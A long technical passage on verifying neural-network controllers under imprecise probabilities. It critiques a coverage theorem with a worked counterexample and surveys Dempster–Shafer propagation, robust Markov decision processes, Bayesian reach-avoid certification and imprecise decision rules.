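For a set of distributions, the loss contains the largest mean squared violation over the set. The proof again raises the upper bound slightly and sets the change in loss to zero. Equation (10) then equates the rate at which the largest mean squared violation falls with twice the largest mean violation, and equation (11) does the same for the lower bound. But the derivative of the largest mean squared violation depends on the distribution that attains it. Minimizing the loss therefore fixes the mean violation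 under that distribution only. Another distribution in the set can have a smaller mean square but a much larger mean, because squaring gives rare, large violations much more weight than frequent, small ones.

A small counterexample shows that this can make the theorem fail. It is a new calculation and does not come from the paper. Take a single start state, β = 0.0002, and two distributions of the score:

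- Under Q₁, the score is 1 with probability 0.0001, −1 with probability 0.0001, and 0 otherwise.
- Under Q₂, the score is always 0.005.

The credal set is the hull of Q₁ and Q₂, so it meets the theorem's compactness condition. Under Q₁, the part of the loss that depends on an upper bound u between 0 and 1 is

0.0001(1 − u)² + 0.0002u = 0.0001 + 0.0001u²,

which is smallest at u = 0. Moving u below 0 increases the loss, because nearly all scores would then lie above the bound. Q₂ makes no difference to this minimum. At u = 0 its squared violation is 0.005² = 0.000025, a quarter of the 0.0001 under Q₁, so Q₁ still determines the maximum. By symmetry, the lower bound also settles at 0, where Q₂ doesn't violate it at all. Networks that output 0 therefore minimise the worst-case loss exactly.

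With λ = 20 the slack is 0.004, and the widened interval runs from −0.004 to 0.004.

| | Q₁ | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared violation of the upper bound | 0.0001 | 0.000025 |
| Mean violation of the upper bound | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Probability of a score outside the widened interval | 0.02% | 100% |

The mean violation under Q₁ is exactly β/2, as the proof requires. Under Q₂ it is fifty times as large, and every score falls outside the interval. The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 95 per cent for every distribution in the set, but the coverage under Q₂ is zero. A mixture with just over 5 per cent of its weight on Q₂ is enough to violate the guarantee. If Q₂ gave −0.005 instead, every score under Q₂ would fall below the reported performance threshold, which is the failure that matters for safety.

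In this example, a λ above 25 would widen the interval enough to include Q₂, but a similar counterexample exists for every λ. If the two rare scores of Q₁ each have a probability p below 1/(4λ²), and β = 2p, then any fixed score between 2λp and √p lies outside the widened interval without affecting the minimum.

Both of the theorem's corollaries fail in the same example. One bounds the difference between the upper and lower expected probabilities of A by 1/λ, which is 0.05 here, but the two values are 0.9998 and 0. The other is the set version of Oala and colleagues' result for individual inputs. It implies that at most a tenth of start states can have an upper probability of a miss above one half, but the only start state in the example has an upper probability of 1.

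The theorem appears in the version that Dutta and colleagues posted in August 2023, and they last revised the paper in March 2025. In their 2025 conference slides, they still state the guarantee for all distributions in the set and do not mention a correction.

The disputed step holds for some sets. It holds, for example, if the distribution of start states is fixed and the scores at each start state follow a distribution from a contaminated class with a bounded range. The worst contamination then puts all its weight on the most extreme score, which maximises both the mean violation and the mean squared violation, so the proof holds in this case.

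The study, however, contaminates the distribution of start states and constructs no set of score distributions. In this setting, the step can fail because the loss at a start state also includes the width of the interval. With β = 0.001, an interval of width 2 at one start state adds 0.002 to the loss. A score 0.03 outside a very narrow interval at another start state adds only about 0.0009, even though it is beyond the slack of 0.02. The worst contamination then puts its weight on the first start state, so correcting the interval at the second lowers the loss only through the weight that the uncontaminated distribution gives the second state.

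### A slack that covers the whole set

A different slack avoids the faulty step. Let L be the worst-case loss that the trained networks attain. Under every distribution in the set, the mean squared violation is at most L, because the penalty on width is never negative. Markov's inequality, applied to the squared violation, then gives

P(the score lies more than t outside the interval) ≤ L/t².

In the counterexample, L is 0.0001 for each bound, or 0.0002 in total. To keep the miss probability to at most 5 per cent, t must be √(0.0002/0.05), or 0.063. The repaired interval therefore runs from −0.063 to 0.063 and contains every score under Q₂. Its slack is about sixteen times the original 0.004. Applying Markov's inequality to the largest mean violation, 0.005 under Q₂, would also give a valid interval, but with a larger slack of 0.10.

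This version uses the loss the networks attained, so they do not need to reach a minimum. It also holds whether or not the upper and lower bounds can move separately.

The repair widens the interval less in ordinary cases. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the original slack is 0.02. Leaving the width penalty out of L gives a repaired slack of 0.036, which increases the interval's total width from 0.48 to 0.51. Keeping the penalty in L would raise the slack to 0.10, so it is better to compute the squared violations separately.

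L is hard to find. A program can average the loss over sampled runs, but a contaminated class also requires the largest loss at any start state. Sherlock cannot compute this maximum, because the loss depends on the simulator's scores as well as on the networks.

### What contamination requires at each start state

Suppose that the start states follow a contaminated class, (1 − α)P + αR. R may then put all its weight on the start state where the interval performs worst. If the coverage is c_P on average under P and c_x at that start state, the overall coverage is

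(1 − α)c_P + αc_x.

With α = 0.1 and perfect coverage under P, reaching 95 per cent coverage requires 0.9 + 0.1c_x ≥ 0.95, so c_x must be at least 50 per cent. The guarantee over distributions requires this minimum at every start state, because R can be concentrated on any one of them. The minimum rises to 75 per cent for α = 0.2 and 90 per cent for α = 0.5. If coverage under P is itself only 95 per cent, the minimum is 95 per cent for any α above zero.

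The requirement is even stricter in a deterministic simulator, where the start state fixes the whole run. The interval then contains the score from a given start state either always or never, so for any α above 0.05 it must contain the score from every start state. With α = 0.1, L is at least a tenth of the largest squared violation. The repaired slack t is therefore at least 1.4 times the largest violation, which widens the interval enough to contain every score.

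These calculations change how the MuJoCo results should be read. The simulators randomise only the start state, so a trained controller without noise of its own should produce the same run each time from the same start. In the tests of the lower bounds, six of the ten tasks had coverage below 100 per cent for at least one value of β. For the humanoid at β = 0.01, about 180 of the 20,000 sampled start states led to a score below the threshold. If R always starts the humanoid from one of these states, the coverage is at most 1 − α. The 95 per cent guarantee is therefore false for these six tasks at those settings if α is above 0.05, even though the measured coverage was at least 99.1 per cent. The study does not report its α, so it is unclear whether its family is small enough to avoid this problem.

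Even if the theorem is correct, its bound would hold for the delivery robot only if the true distributions belonged to the assumed sets, which is a stated premise of the paper. A polished floor changes the score from a given position and speed. Contaminating the distribution of start states does not represent this change unless the floor is part of the start state. The engineers would need a separate set of score distributions for each start state, wide enough to include the distribution on stone, and the study gives no method for constructing such a set.

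*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey of statistical verification, advises engineers to check whether the input distribution comes from the problem or was constructed by them, for example by sampling uniformly. The test of the simulated robots samples start states uniformly by design. Nobody has reason to think that a hospital robot's start states are distributed uniformly across all positions, speeds and arrangements of people.

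### Whether the family contains the uniform distribution

Dutta and colleagues write that their family contains the uniform distribution over the whole start region, so the second test is a distribution shift for conformal prediction but not for the INN. Their comparison of the two methods relies on this claim, and whether it is true depends on how one defines P.

The slides describe the family as convex combinations of the uniform distributions over the whole region and over each of the 20 boxes, with contamination added. If the weights are free, the claim is true even without contamination, because all the weight can go to the uniform distribution over the whole region.

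Suppose P is the distribution the method sampled from, with a fixed weight of 1/21 on the whole region and on each box. Contamination can only add probability to (1 − α)P, so the uniform distribution U can equal (1 − α)P + αR only if (1 − α)P gives no part of the region more probability than U does.

In the ant task the start state has 29 dimensions, so a box half as wide as the region in each dimension fills 1/2²⁹ of the region's volume, or about one part in 537 million. If the box lies inside the region, the density of P within it is at least (1 + 2²⁹)/21, or about 25.6 million, times that of U. So 1 − α can be at most 3.9 × 10⁻⁸. With α this close to 1, the family includes practically every distribution of start states, and the guarantee requires practically 95 per cent coverage at each start state.

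The problem is smaller in low dimensions but remains. In the inverted pendulum's four dimensions, each box fills a sixteenth of the region, so at least two of 20 boxes inside the region must overlap. Where two overlap, the density of P is at least 33/21 times that of U, so α must be at least 0.36.

The algorithm also does not trim boxes that extend beyond the region. If any box does, P gives some probability to start states that U excludes, and no α below 1 is large enough. If its centre were chosen uniformly at random, a box in 29 dimensions would have about a 1 in 537 million chance of fitting inside the region. The search does not choose centres at random, but it has no rule to keep them away from the edges.

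Free weights solve the membership problem but make training harder, because the loss must then be the worst case over all possible weights. If the program instead minimises the average over all 4,200 runs, the argument for one distribution gives a miss rate of at most 1/λ under the equal mixture. But all the misses could come from the 200 runs sampled across the whole region, which make up a twenty-first of the mixture. The bound on the miss rate for uniform start states is therefore 21/λ. At λ = 20 this is 105 per cent, which is uninformative because no miss rate can exceed 100 per cent.

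Restoring the 95 per cent would require λ = 420. With β = 0.001, this raises the slack from 0.02 to 0.42 and lowers the inverted pendulum's threshold from 0.98 to 0.58. The larger slack would cover every mixture of the 21 uniform distributions, since no mixture can give any of them more than 21 times its weight in the training data. It would still not cover an arbitrary contamination R.

### From the average over all runs to a finite sample

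The original theorem and the repaired slack both use the population loss, which is the average over all runs the distributions could produce. Training minimises a loss on a finite number of runs. The theorem has no term for the difference between these two losses, so the stated coverage is the same for 42 runs as for 4,200.

The difference can be large because the INN has more adjustable weights than training runs. Three networks, each with two layers of 50 units, have 8,553 weights in total for a four-dimensional start state and 15,003 for a 47-dimensional one, and they are trained on 4,200 runs. Such an ensemble can fit those runs much more closely than new ones, so the mean violation can be β/2 or less on the training runs but far larger on new runs.

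Rare outcomes add to the problem. In the counterexample, Q₁ produces a score of 1 or −1 only twice in 10,000 runs on average, so a sample of 4,200 runs from Q₁ has a 43 per cent chance of containing neither score. The loss on such a sample does not reflect the outcomes that determine the population loss.

Held-out runs allow a statistical correction, but a simple one greatly increases the slack. Suppose the squared violation cannot exceed 1, and engineers measure an average of 0.0002 on 4,000 independent held-out runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can fall below the true mean, adds 0.019 to this average at 95 per cent confidence. The repaired slack for 95 per cent coverage then grows from 0.063 to 0.63, and it is valid only for the distribution that produced the held-out runs. Conformal prediction avoids this increase by ranking the errors on the same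 runs, because the result does not depend on how large the rarest errors might be.

No correction of this kind can give the full guarantee for a contaminated class without further assumptions. For α above 0.05, the guarantee requires some minimum coverage at each start state. Lei and Wasserman's result implies that no number of runs can secure this with finite intervals when start states vary continuously. The engineers would have to assume something about the system itself, such as a limit on how quickly the score can change between neighbouring start states. If the robot's clearance could change by at most 2 centimetres for each centimetre its starting position moved, one simulated run would bound the clearance of all runs that start nearby. Such a limit doesn't hold if the score jumps, for example when the robot clips a doorframe.

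## Carrying sets of probabilities through the control loop

The imprecise neural network predicts the score of a run from its start state, without modeling the steps in between. Engineers can also model a single step of the closed loop, including its uncertainty, and combine the steps into bounds on the run. This takes more work, but they can reuse the step model for other tasks and controllers. Uncertainty first enters a step through the controller's observation.

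### An uncertain observation

A sensor measures the delivery robot's distance to the wall. The engineers believe its error is roughly normal but know the mean error only to within a few centimetres. A probability box, or p-box, represents such knowledge with two curves that give lower and upper limits on the probability P(X ≤ x) for every x. The p-box is the credal set of all distributions whose cumulative probabilities lie between the curves. For example, if X is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean somewhere between 0 and 1, P(X ≤ 0) lies between 0.16 and 0.50.

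Programs usually work with a discrete version, a Dempster–Shafer structure, which is a list of intervals with weights that sum to 1. Each weight applies to its interval as a whole, with no assumption about how it is distributed inside. Suppose the weights for the distance to the wall are 0.5 for 1.0–1.4 metres, 0.3 for 1.2–1.8 and 0.2 for 1.7–2.5. The lower probability that the wall is closer than 1.5 metres is 0.5, because only the first interval lies entirely below 1.5. The upper probability is 0.8, because part of the second interval also lies below 1.5.

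Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, pass Dempster-Shafer structures, which are sets of weighted intervals, through ReLU networks, the kind that Sherlock analyses. They bound the probability that the output satisfies a rule, whereas most verification programs try to prove the rule for every input in a region. Their simplest version goes through the network neuron by neuron. It adds the intervals by interval arithmetic, combines their probability weights, and sets negative values to zero.

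This version quickly loses precision, as one of their small examples shows. The inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−2, 2] and [−1, 1], and the first layer computes x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Both results range over [−3, 3], but they cannot both be 3, because that would require x₁ = 3. The possible pairs fill a tilted rectangle with an area of 16, while the two intervals allow a square with an area of 36. Each further layer adds more impossible combinations.

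A zonotope avoids most of this loss. It is a shape built from a centre and a sum of line segments, and the tilted rectangle is a simple case. A layer's weighted sums turn one zonotope exactly into another, so only the ReLUs introduce error. The improved method has four steps:

1. Cut the range of each input into intervals, with weights taken from its p-box.
2. Form a box for every combination of intervals and multiply their weights, which assumes that the inputs are independent.
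3. Send each box through the network as a zonotope, enlarging it at every ReLU whose input can have either sign.
4. Add the weights of the final zonotopes that lie entirely where the rule holds to get the lower probability, and of those that at least touch this region to get the upper one.

In the small example, the second layer subtracts and adds the two results. The sum reaches 2 exactly when x₁ is at least 1, which has a probability of 0.25 for uniformly distributed inputs. With 1,000 intervals per input, plain interval arithmetic bounds this probability between 0.062 and 0.502, and zonotopes bound it between 0.250 and 0.251. Both calculations took about three seconds. Using more intervals barely tightens the bounds from plain interval arithmetic, which were already 0.05 and 0.52 with 100 intervals.

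### Bounds for aircraft and rocket controllers

The standard benchmark for such methods is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers, and outputs a score for each of five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One common test measures how often a network gives "clear of conflict" the highest score, making it the least preferred advisory. A second benchmark is a rocket lander whose controller should keep the rocket from tilting further.

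The table compares Goubault and Putot's bounds with results from ProbStars, a 2023 method by Tran and colleagues for normally distributed inputs. ProbStars' fast setting gives bounds, and its thorough setting gives a single value. Times are in seconds.

| Test | Goubault and Putot | ProbStars, fast | ProbStars, thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, network 1-6 | 0–2.0% (46) | 0.0003–5.3% (207) | 0.002% (1,424) |
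| ACAS Xu, network 2-9 | 0–7.7% (51) | 0.03–10.7% (505) | 0.10% (4,561) |
| ACAS Xu, network 3-1 | 1.7–8.8% (44) | 3.1–7.3% (203) | 4.5% (1,086) |
| ACAS Xu, network 3-7 | 0.006–13.6% (44) | 0.2–7.5% (331) | 0.40% (2,598) |
| Rocket, rule 1, network 0 | 0–3.4% (78) | 0–6.7% (1,159) | below 0.0001% (5,904) |
| Rocket, rule 2, network 0 | 0–1.4% (84) | 0–10.5% (2,216) | 0% (13,133) |

*A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* presents these results as a better trade-off between tightness and efficiency. The new method was 3 to 10 times faster than ProbStars on the nine ACAS Xu networks tested, but its bounds were narrower on only three. On the rocket, it was faster and had lower upper bounds in all four tests. The speed advantage may be larger than the table shows, because the ProbStars times come from the ProbStars paper, which used a slightly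 stronger computer. When Goubault and Putot reran a few of those analyses, the runs took longer than the published times.

The new method also has the advantage of fully guaranteed bounds. In another ACAS Xu test, ProbStars gave bounds of 0.9801 and 0.9804 in its fast setting but a value of 0.977 in its thorough setting, so at least one of these results must be wrong. The new method gave exactly 1 in the same test.

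The amount of computation depends on how finely the user cuts the inputs. For the first four rows of the table, Goubault and Putot chose the cuts by hand, which produced 600,000 boxes. They also tried a simple algorithm that keeps cutting the most influential inputs more finely until the bounds are less than 0.05 apart. It took 112 seconds on network 1-6 and reached an upper bound of 2.8 per cent.

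Looseness that hardly matters in a test of a single output can make a bound on a whole run useless, because a controller makes many decisions. If each of 50 decisions could fail with a probability equal to the upper bound of 2 per cent, the chance of at least one failure would be 64 per cent. With the thorough value of 0.002 per cent, it would be about 0.1 per cent.

### Inputs that depend on each other

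The zonotope method requires independent inputs because it multiplies their weights. A robot's speed and its distance to the wall are dependent, because the controller slows down near walls. Dropping the independence assumption can raise the upper probability substantially. In the small example with normal inputs, plain interval arithmetic gave an upper probability of 0.20 for independent inputs and 0.59 when nothing was assumed about their dependence.

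Engineers often know something between these extremes, and they can express it with a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on each other, separately from the distribution of each one. An imprecise copula sets lower and upper limits on that function. Suppose two sensors each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that both fail is 0.01 if the failures are independent, and anywhere from 0 to 0.1 if their dependence is unknown. Limits on the copula narrow that range.

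*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) combines imprecise copulas with interval belief structures, which are Dempster–Shafer structures whose weights are intervals. The method uses the copula's bounds to find the smallest and largest possible probability of each combination of input intervals. It then adds the intervals as before and records which input combinations led to which output intervals. From this record it calculates bounds on the copula between the neurons of the next layer, which depend on each other because they share inputs. At a ReLU, it merges all intervals that reach zero or below, because the copula is poorly defined where probability collects at a single point. This widens the bounds but keeps them valid.

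The amount of computation grows exponentially with both the number of neurons and the number of intervals. With five inputs and ten intervals each, one neuron in the first layer has 100,000 combinations. A neuron in the second layer that adds five such results would have 10²⁵ unless the program merges some of them. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues had not yet implemented the method, so there are no running times or bounds to compare with those for ACAS Xu.

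### From one step to fifty

Suppose engineers know that the probability of the robot failing in any single step is between 0.01 and 0.03. Then the probability that it completes n steps without failure is between 0.97ⁿ and 0.99ⁿ.

| Steps | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
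| 200 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

If the probability of success at each step is uncertain by one percentage point either way, the robot could usually succeed over 50 steps or fail almost four times in five. The gap between the upper and lower bounds peaks at about 54 steps and shrinks after that only because the robot will probably fail in either case. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower keeps growing by about 2 per cent with every step.

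These bounds hold whether the failure probability stays the same or changes from step to step. A higher failure probability always hurts, so the worst case is 0.03 at every step and the best is 0.01 at every step. This reasoning does not apply when a failure can help.

### When a failure can help

To dock, the robot gives its motor two short pulses and must move forward exactly one notch. Two successful pulses overshoot the dock and two failures fall short, so exactly one pulse must fail. Each pulse fails with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

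If that probability is a fixed but unknown p, docking succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), which ranges from 0.32 at either end of the interval to 0.50 at p = 0.5. If the two pulses can have different probabilities p and q, docking succeeds with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). With p = 0.2 and q = 0.8, this is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. The upper bound rises further if the second probability can depend on the outcome of the first pulse. It may be 0.2 after a success and 0.8 after a failure, in which case docking succeeds with probability 0.80 whatever the first outcome.

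| Assumption about the failure probability | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| It is 0.2 for both pulses or 0.8 for both | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| It has one fixed value between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| It may differ between pulses but not react to outcomes | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| It may depend on the outcome of the first pulse | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The first row shows the results of running two networks separately, one that forecasts 0.2 for each pulse and one that forecasts 0.8. Although these forecasts differ widely, both networks give 0.32 for docking. The other values between 0.2 and 0.8 enter only if the engineer takes the convex hull of the forecasts for a single pulse, and they change the docking result. Taking the hull of the two forecasts for the whole manoeuvre would leave it at 0.32.

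*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) describes a programming language in which programmers have to state such assumptions. Every unknown probability has a name. In one example, a robot makes two moves that each succeed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The two probabilities have separate names, so they can differ but cannot depend on outcomes, as in the table's third row. The probability that both moves succeed is then between 0.36 and 0.81.

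Two branches of a program that use the same name share one unknown value. But the compiler rejects a program that uses a name twice along the same path, because the second use could mean either the same outcome again or a new outcome with the same probability. Liell-Cock and Staton contrast their approach with the standard mathematical model of sets of distributions, which lets an unknown probability depend on an earlier outcome, as in the last row.

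### The robust Bellman equation

Long runs have too many possible sequences of outcomes to work through, so engineers calculate backwards, one step at a time. They divide the corridor into cells and treat each cell as a state of a Markov decision process. The process consists of states, actions, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for each transition. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The next state may depend only on the present state and action, so a state has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as the robot's speed.

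In an interval Markov decision process, engineers know only a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. A robust Markov decision process is more general and allows any set of transition probabilities. If 𝒫(s, a) is the set for state s and action a, the best guaranteed value V satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

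The inner minimum is the lower prevision of a gamble, which is the reward plus the value of the state the robot reaches. To evaluate an existing controller, engineers replace the outer maximum with the controller's own action. Changing the inner minimum to a maximum then gives the upper bound on the controller's value. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) credits the equation to Iyengar (2005), and the condition under which it works to both Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005).

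A program can start with any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) restates the result that this operation is a contraction with a single fixed point. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95, 90 passes reduce it to 1 per cent or less. For a run of exactly 50 steps, 50 passes backwards from the end give the answer even without discounting.

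When the probabilities are given as intervals, we can find the inner minimum by sorting the possible next states by value. Suppose the robot can move to the cell ahead, stay where it is, or drift towards the wall. There are no rewards along the way, and the value of a cell is the probability of reaching the goal from it.

| Next state | Value | Limits on its probability | Worst case | Best case |
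|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell ahead | 0.9 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Same cell | 0.7 | 0.10–0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Near the wall | 0.2 | 0.05–0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The lower limits add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 of the probability to distribute. The worst case adds 0.15 to the wall, which brings it to its upper limit, and the remaining 0.10 to the same cell. The value is 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.72. The best case fills the highest-valued states first and gives 0.835. The rule is the same as for box credal sets, but here the values change with every pass, so the program has to sort the states again each time.

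### Rectangular sets

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This is correct only if the set of transition probabilities contains every combination of these distributions, a property called rectangularity. In the docking example, the state after the first pulse records whether that pulse failed. A rectangular set therefore has one unknown probability for the state "one failure" and another for "no failure", and the equation gives the bounds in the table's last row, 0.20 and 0.80.

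Uncertainty sets that arise from physical causes are often not rectangular. If the robot's wheels are worn, they slip more in every cell, but a rectangular set allows worn wheels in one cell and new ones in the next. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines the rectangular extension of a set as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Because the extension contains the original set, its bounds remain valid, though they may be wider than necessary.

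The wider interval also remains valid when the transition probabilities change during a run. Grand-Clément shows that an opponent who can change these probabilities at every step, based on the full history, can do no more harm against a fixed controller than one who picks a single worst distribution for each state and action. The lower bound of 0.22 for 50 steps therefore holds even if the floor gets more slippery during the run, as long as the failure probability at each step, given the history, never exceeds 0.03.

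Without rectangularity, a changing environment can be much worse than a fixed one. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a system has two states and earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One transition model always sends it to the first state, another always sends it to the second, and the uncertainty set contains all mixtures of the two. With γ = 0.9, the system earns about 5.0 out of a possible 10 under the worst fixed mixture. An opponent who alternates between the two models can make the system switch states at every step, so it earns nothing.

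Engineers who are sure that an unknown value is fixed may want the narrower bounds, but these are hard to compute in general. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that, without rectangularity, finding the best controller is strongly NP-hard and the usual contracting operators do not exist. The problem is easier if the controller is already chosen and only one number is unknown. Engineers can then repeat an ordinary calculation for many values of that number and take the lowest result. For docking, this would give the bounds of 0.32 and 0.50.

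Grand-Clément also describes a weaker form of the condition, s-rectangularity, which keeps the choices for different states independent but lets the choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other. This suits a robot that knows exactly one side of a doorway, left or right, is slippery but doesn't know which. The best controller may then have to choose a side at random.

### Where the intervals come from

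The simplest way to obtain intervals is to count transitions in recorded runs. Suppose the controller took the same action on 1,000 visits to a cell, and 700 of them led to the cell ahead. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability lies within 0.043 of 0.70 with 95 per cent confidence. But a bound on a whole run requires all the intervals to hold at once. A corridor with 1,000 cells and five possible next states for each has 5,000 intervals if the controller takes one action per cell. They all hold with 95 per cent confidence if each has a probability of at most 0.00001 of missing the true value. This stricter requirement increases the margin from 0.043 to 0.078. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 61,000 visits to each cell.

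The data give 95 per cent confidence that every interval contains the true transition probability. If they all do, the probability of success is at least the computed bound. The 95 per cent confidence applies to the intervals, not a particular controller, so it still holds if engineers use the same data to choose among controllers, as long as the intervals cover every action those controllers could take. Engineers who have only one fixed controller can count successful runs instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 runs are enough to estimate the 50-step success probability to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

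Both layers depend on the cells being good states. A robot at the left edge of a cell may hit the wall more often than one in the middle, and the recorded frequency averages over the positions the robot happened to visit. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for systems whose equations are known except for random noise and some imprecise parameters. It combines samples of the noise with a worst-case analysis over the parameters to obtain probability intervals that hold with a confidence the user chooses. The best controller for the resulting interval process can then be converted into one for the continuous system, with the same guarantee at the same confidence. In the paper's benchmarks, controllers designed this way were more robust to changes in the parameters than those that ignored the imprecision.

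### A Bayesian network as the dynamics model

When nobody knows the equations, engineers can train a network to predict the next state. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, instead of a single set of weights. They compute a lower bound on the probability that a system reaches a goal within N steps without entering an unsafe region. Their method divides the space into cells and works backwards:

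1. Give each cell in the goal a value of 1 and every other cell 0.
2. Go back one step. For each safe cell outside the goal, draw sets of weights from the posterior and widen each into a small box of weights.
3. For every box, compute a range that contains all next states for any position in the cell, any weights in the box and all but the largest noise.
4. Keep the box if every next state in this range has a value of at least v, a threshold taken from the best cells nearby.
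5. Set the cell's new value to v, multiplied by the posterior probability of the boxes it has kept and by the probability that the noise stays in range.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the calculation reaches the start. The last factor compounds with each time step, like any other uncertainty about that step. In the experiments, the noise stayed in range with a probability of 0.99 in each of four dimensions, which gives 0.96 per time step. The bound for a start state ten time steps from the goal therefore can't exceed 0.67, however good the controller is.

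Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a point that moves through three obstacle courses and whose state consists of two positions and two velocities. They first certified a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Then they built a second controller by trying 100 forces in each cell and keeping the one with the highest lower bound. The table shows the share of 500 simulated runs that succeeded, the average lower bound over all cells, and the share of cells with a lower bound above zero.

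| Course | Controller | Simulated success | Average lower bound | Cells with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Learned | 79% | 0.21 | 64% |
| v1 | Built for the bound | 94% | 0.79 | 81% |
| v2 | Learned | 81% | 0.19 | 48% |
| v2 | Built for the bound | 94% | 0.60 | 62% |
| Zigzag | Learned | 82% | 0.19 | 19% |
| Zigzag | Built for the bound | 100% | 0.71 | 91% |

The second controller also performed better in the simulations, so optimising the bound improved the system's simulated behaviour as well as making it easier to certify. Certifying one controller for 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and building one took eight. Dividing each of n dimensions into m parts gives mⁿ cells, so the amount of computation rises steeply with the dimension. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, report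 certifying controllers in problems of more than ten dimensions, where a grid with ten parts per dimension would need over ten billion cells.

Some of the looseness in the bound comes from the computation rather than the system. In a test with smaller networks, the average bound was 0.81 for one layer, 0.76 for two and 0.62 for three, although the networks all predicted about equally well. Drawing more samples from the posterior raised the three-layer bound to 0.87 and took one and a half times as long.

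The certificate is a lower bound on the probability of success under the model, and Wicker and colleagues note that it is valid only for one specific posterior. On the first course, they compared two ways of approximating the posterior. Variational inference, a fast method that tends to underestimate uncertainty, gave the learned controller an average bound of 0.40. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampling method, gave 0.21. The simulated success rates were much closer, at 83 and 79 per cent. An overconfident dynamics model can therefore raise the certified bound without making the robot safer.

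The model also draws new weights from the posterior at every step of a run, although a real robot's dynamics stay the same throughout. Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to per-step failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03. Redrawing at every step gives a failure probability of 0.02 per step and a success probability of 0.36 over 50 steps. If one value holds for the whole run, the average success probability is 0.41. Redrawing gives the more cautious estimate here, but not in the docking example with values of 0.2 and 0.8, where it gives a success probability of 0.50, compared with 0.32 when either value is held fixed.

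### An ensemble as the dynamics model

An ensemble can replace the posterior and remove the need for weights on the models. Each member predicts a distribution Pᵢ over the next cell. For a fixed controller π, the lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal then follows from

V(s, t) = min over i of Σ Pᵢ(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′, t + 1),

with the value fixed at 1 in the goal and 0 in unsafe cells. This is the robust Bellman equation for the hull of the members' forecasts. Using the lowest and highest probability for each cell instead gives an interval process with wider bounds.

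The equation allows a different member in every cell, so it treats the ensemble as a rectangular set, although the engineers may believe that a single member is right everywhere. Simulating whole runs with each member separately gives narrower bounds, but these do not account for a robot that behaves like network 1 on linoleum and like network 2 on stone. Since networks are often accurate in different parts of the state space, the wider bounds are usually easier to defend.

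Neither calculation corrects an error that all the members share, and such an error compounds over successive steps. For example, if every member gives a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.03 per step on stone, but the true value is 0.05, the upper end of the range is only 0.02 too low. Yet the true probability of completing 50 steps is 0.08, far below the ensemble's lower bound of 0.22.

Calibration can widen the sets, but a guarantee for each step is weak over a whole run. If the credal set has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true distribution at each step, the chances add up to 250 per cent over 50 steps, so every run could contain a miss. Guaranteeing with 95 per cent probability that all 50 sets contain the true distribution would require a miss rate of 0.1 per cent per step. Under the ranking rule of conformal prediction, this requires at least 999 calibration cases, all from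 runs of the controller the robot will use.

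## Choosing actions with lower and upper previsions

If one action has the highest expected payoff under every distribution in the credal set, the controller can choose that action. If the best action depends on the distribution, the controller needs a decision rule, because bounds on the outcome of a run do not determine the choice by themselves. Two rules can lead to different actions from the same forecasts.

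### Three decision rules

Suppose the delivery robot can brake instead of continuing, and that braking has a certain payoff of 0.35. The three networks give continuing expected payoffs of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.60. The literature on imprecise probabilities offers three main rules for such a choice:

- Γ-maximin chooses the action with the highest lower prevision. Γ is a traditional symbol for the set of distributions.
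- Maximality, which comes from Walley, rejects action a if some other action b has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set, so that L(b − a) > 0. It allows all other actions.
- E-admissibility, which comes from Levi, allows an action if at least one distribution in the set gives it the highest expected payoff.

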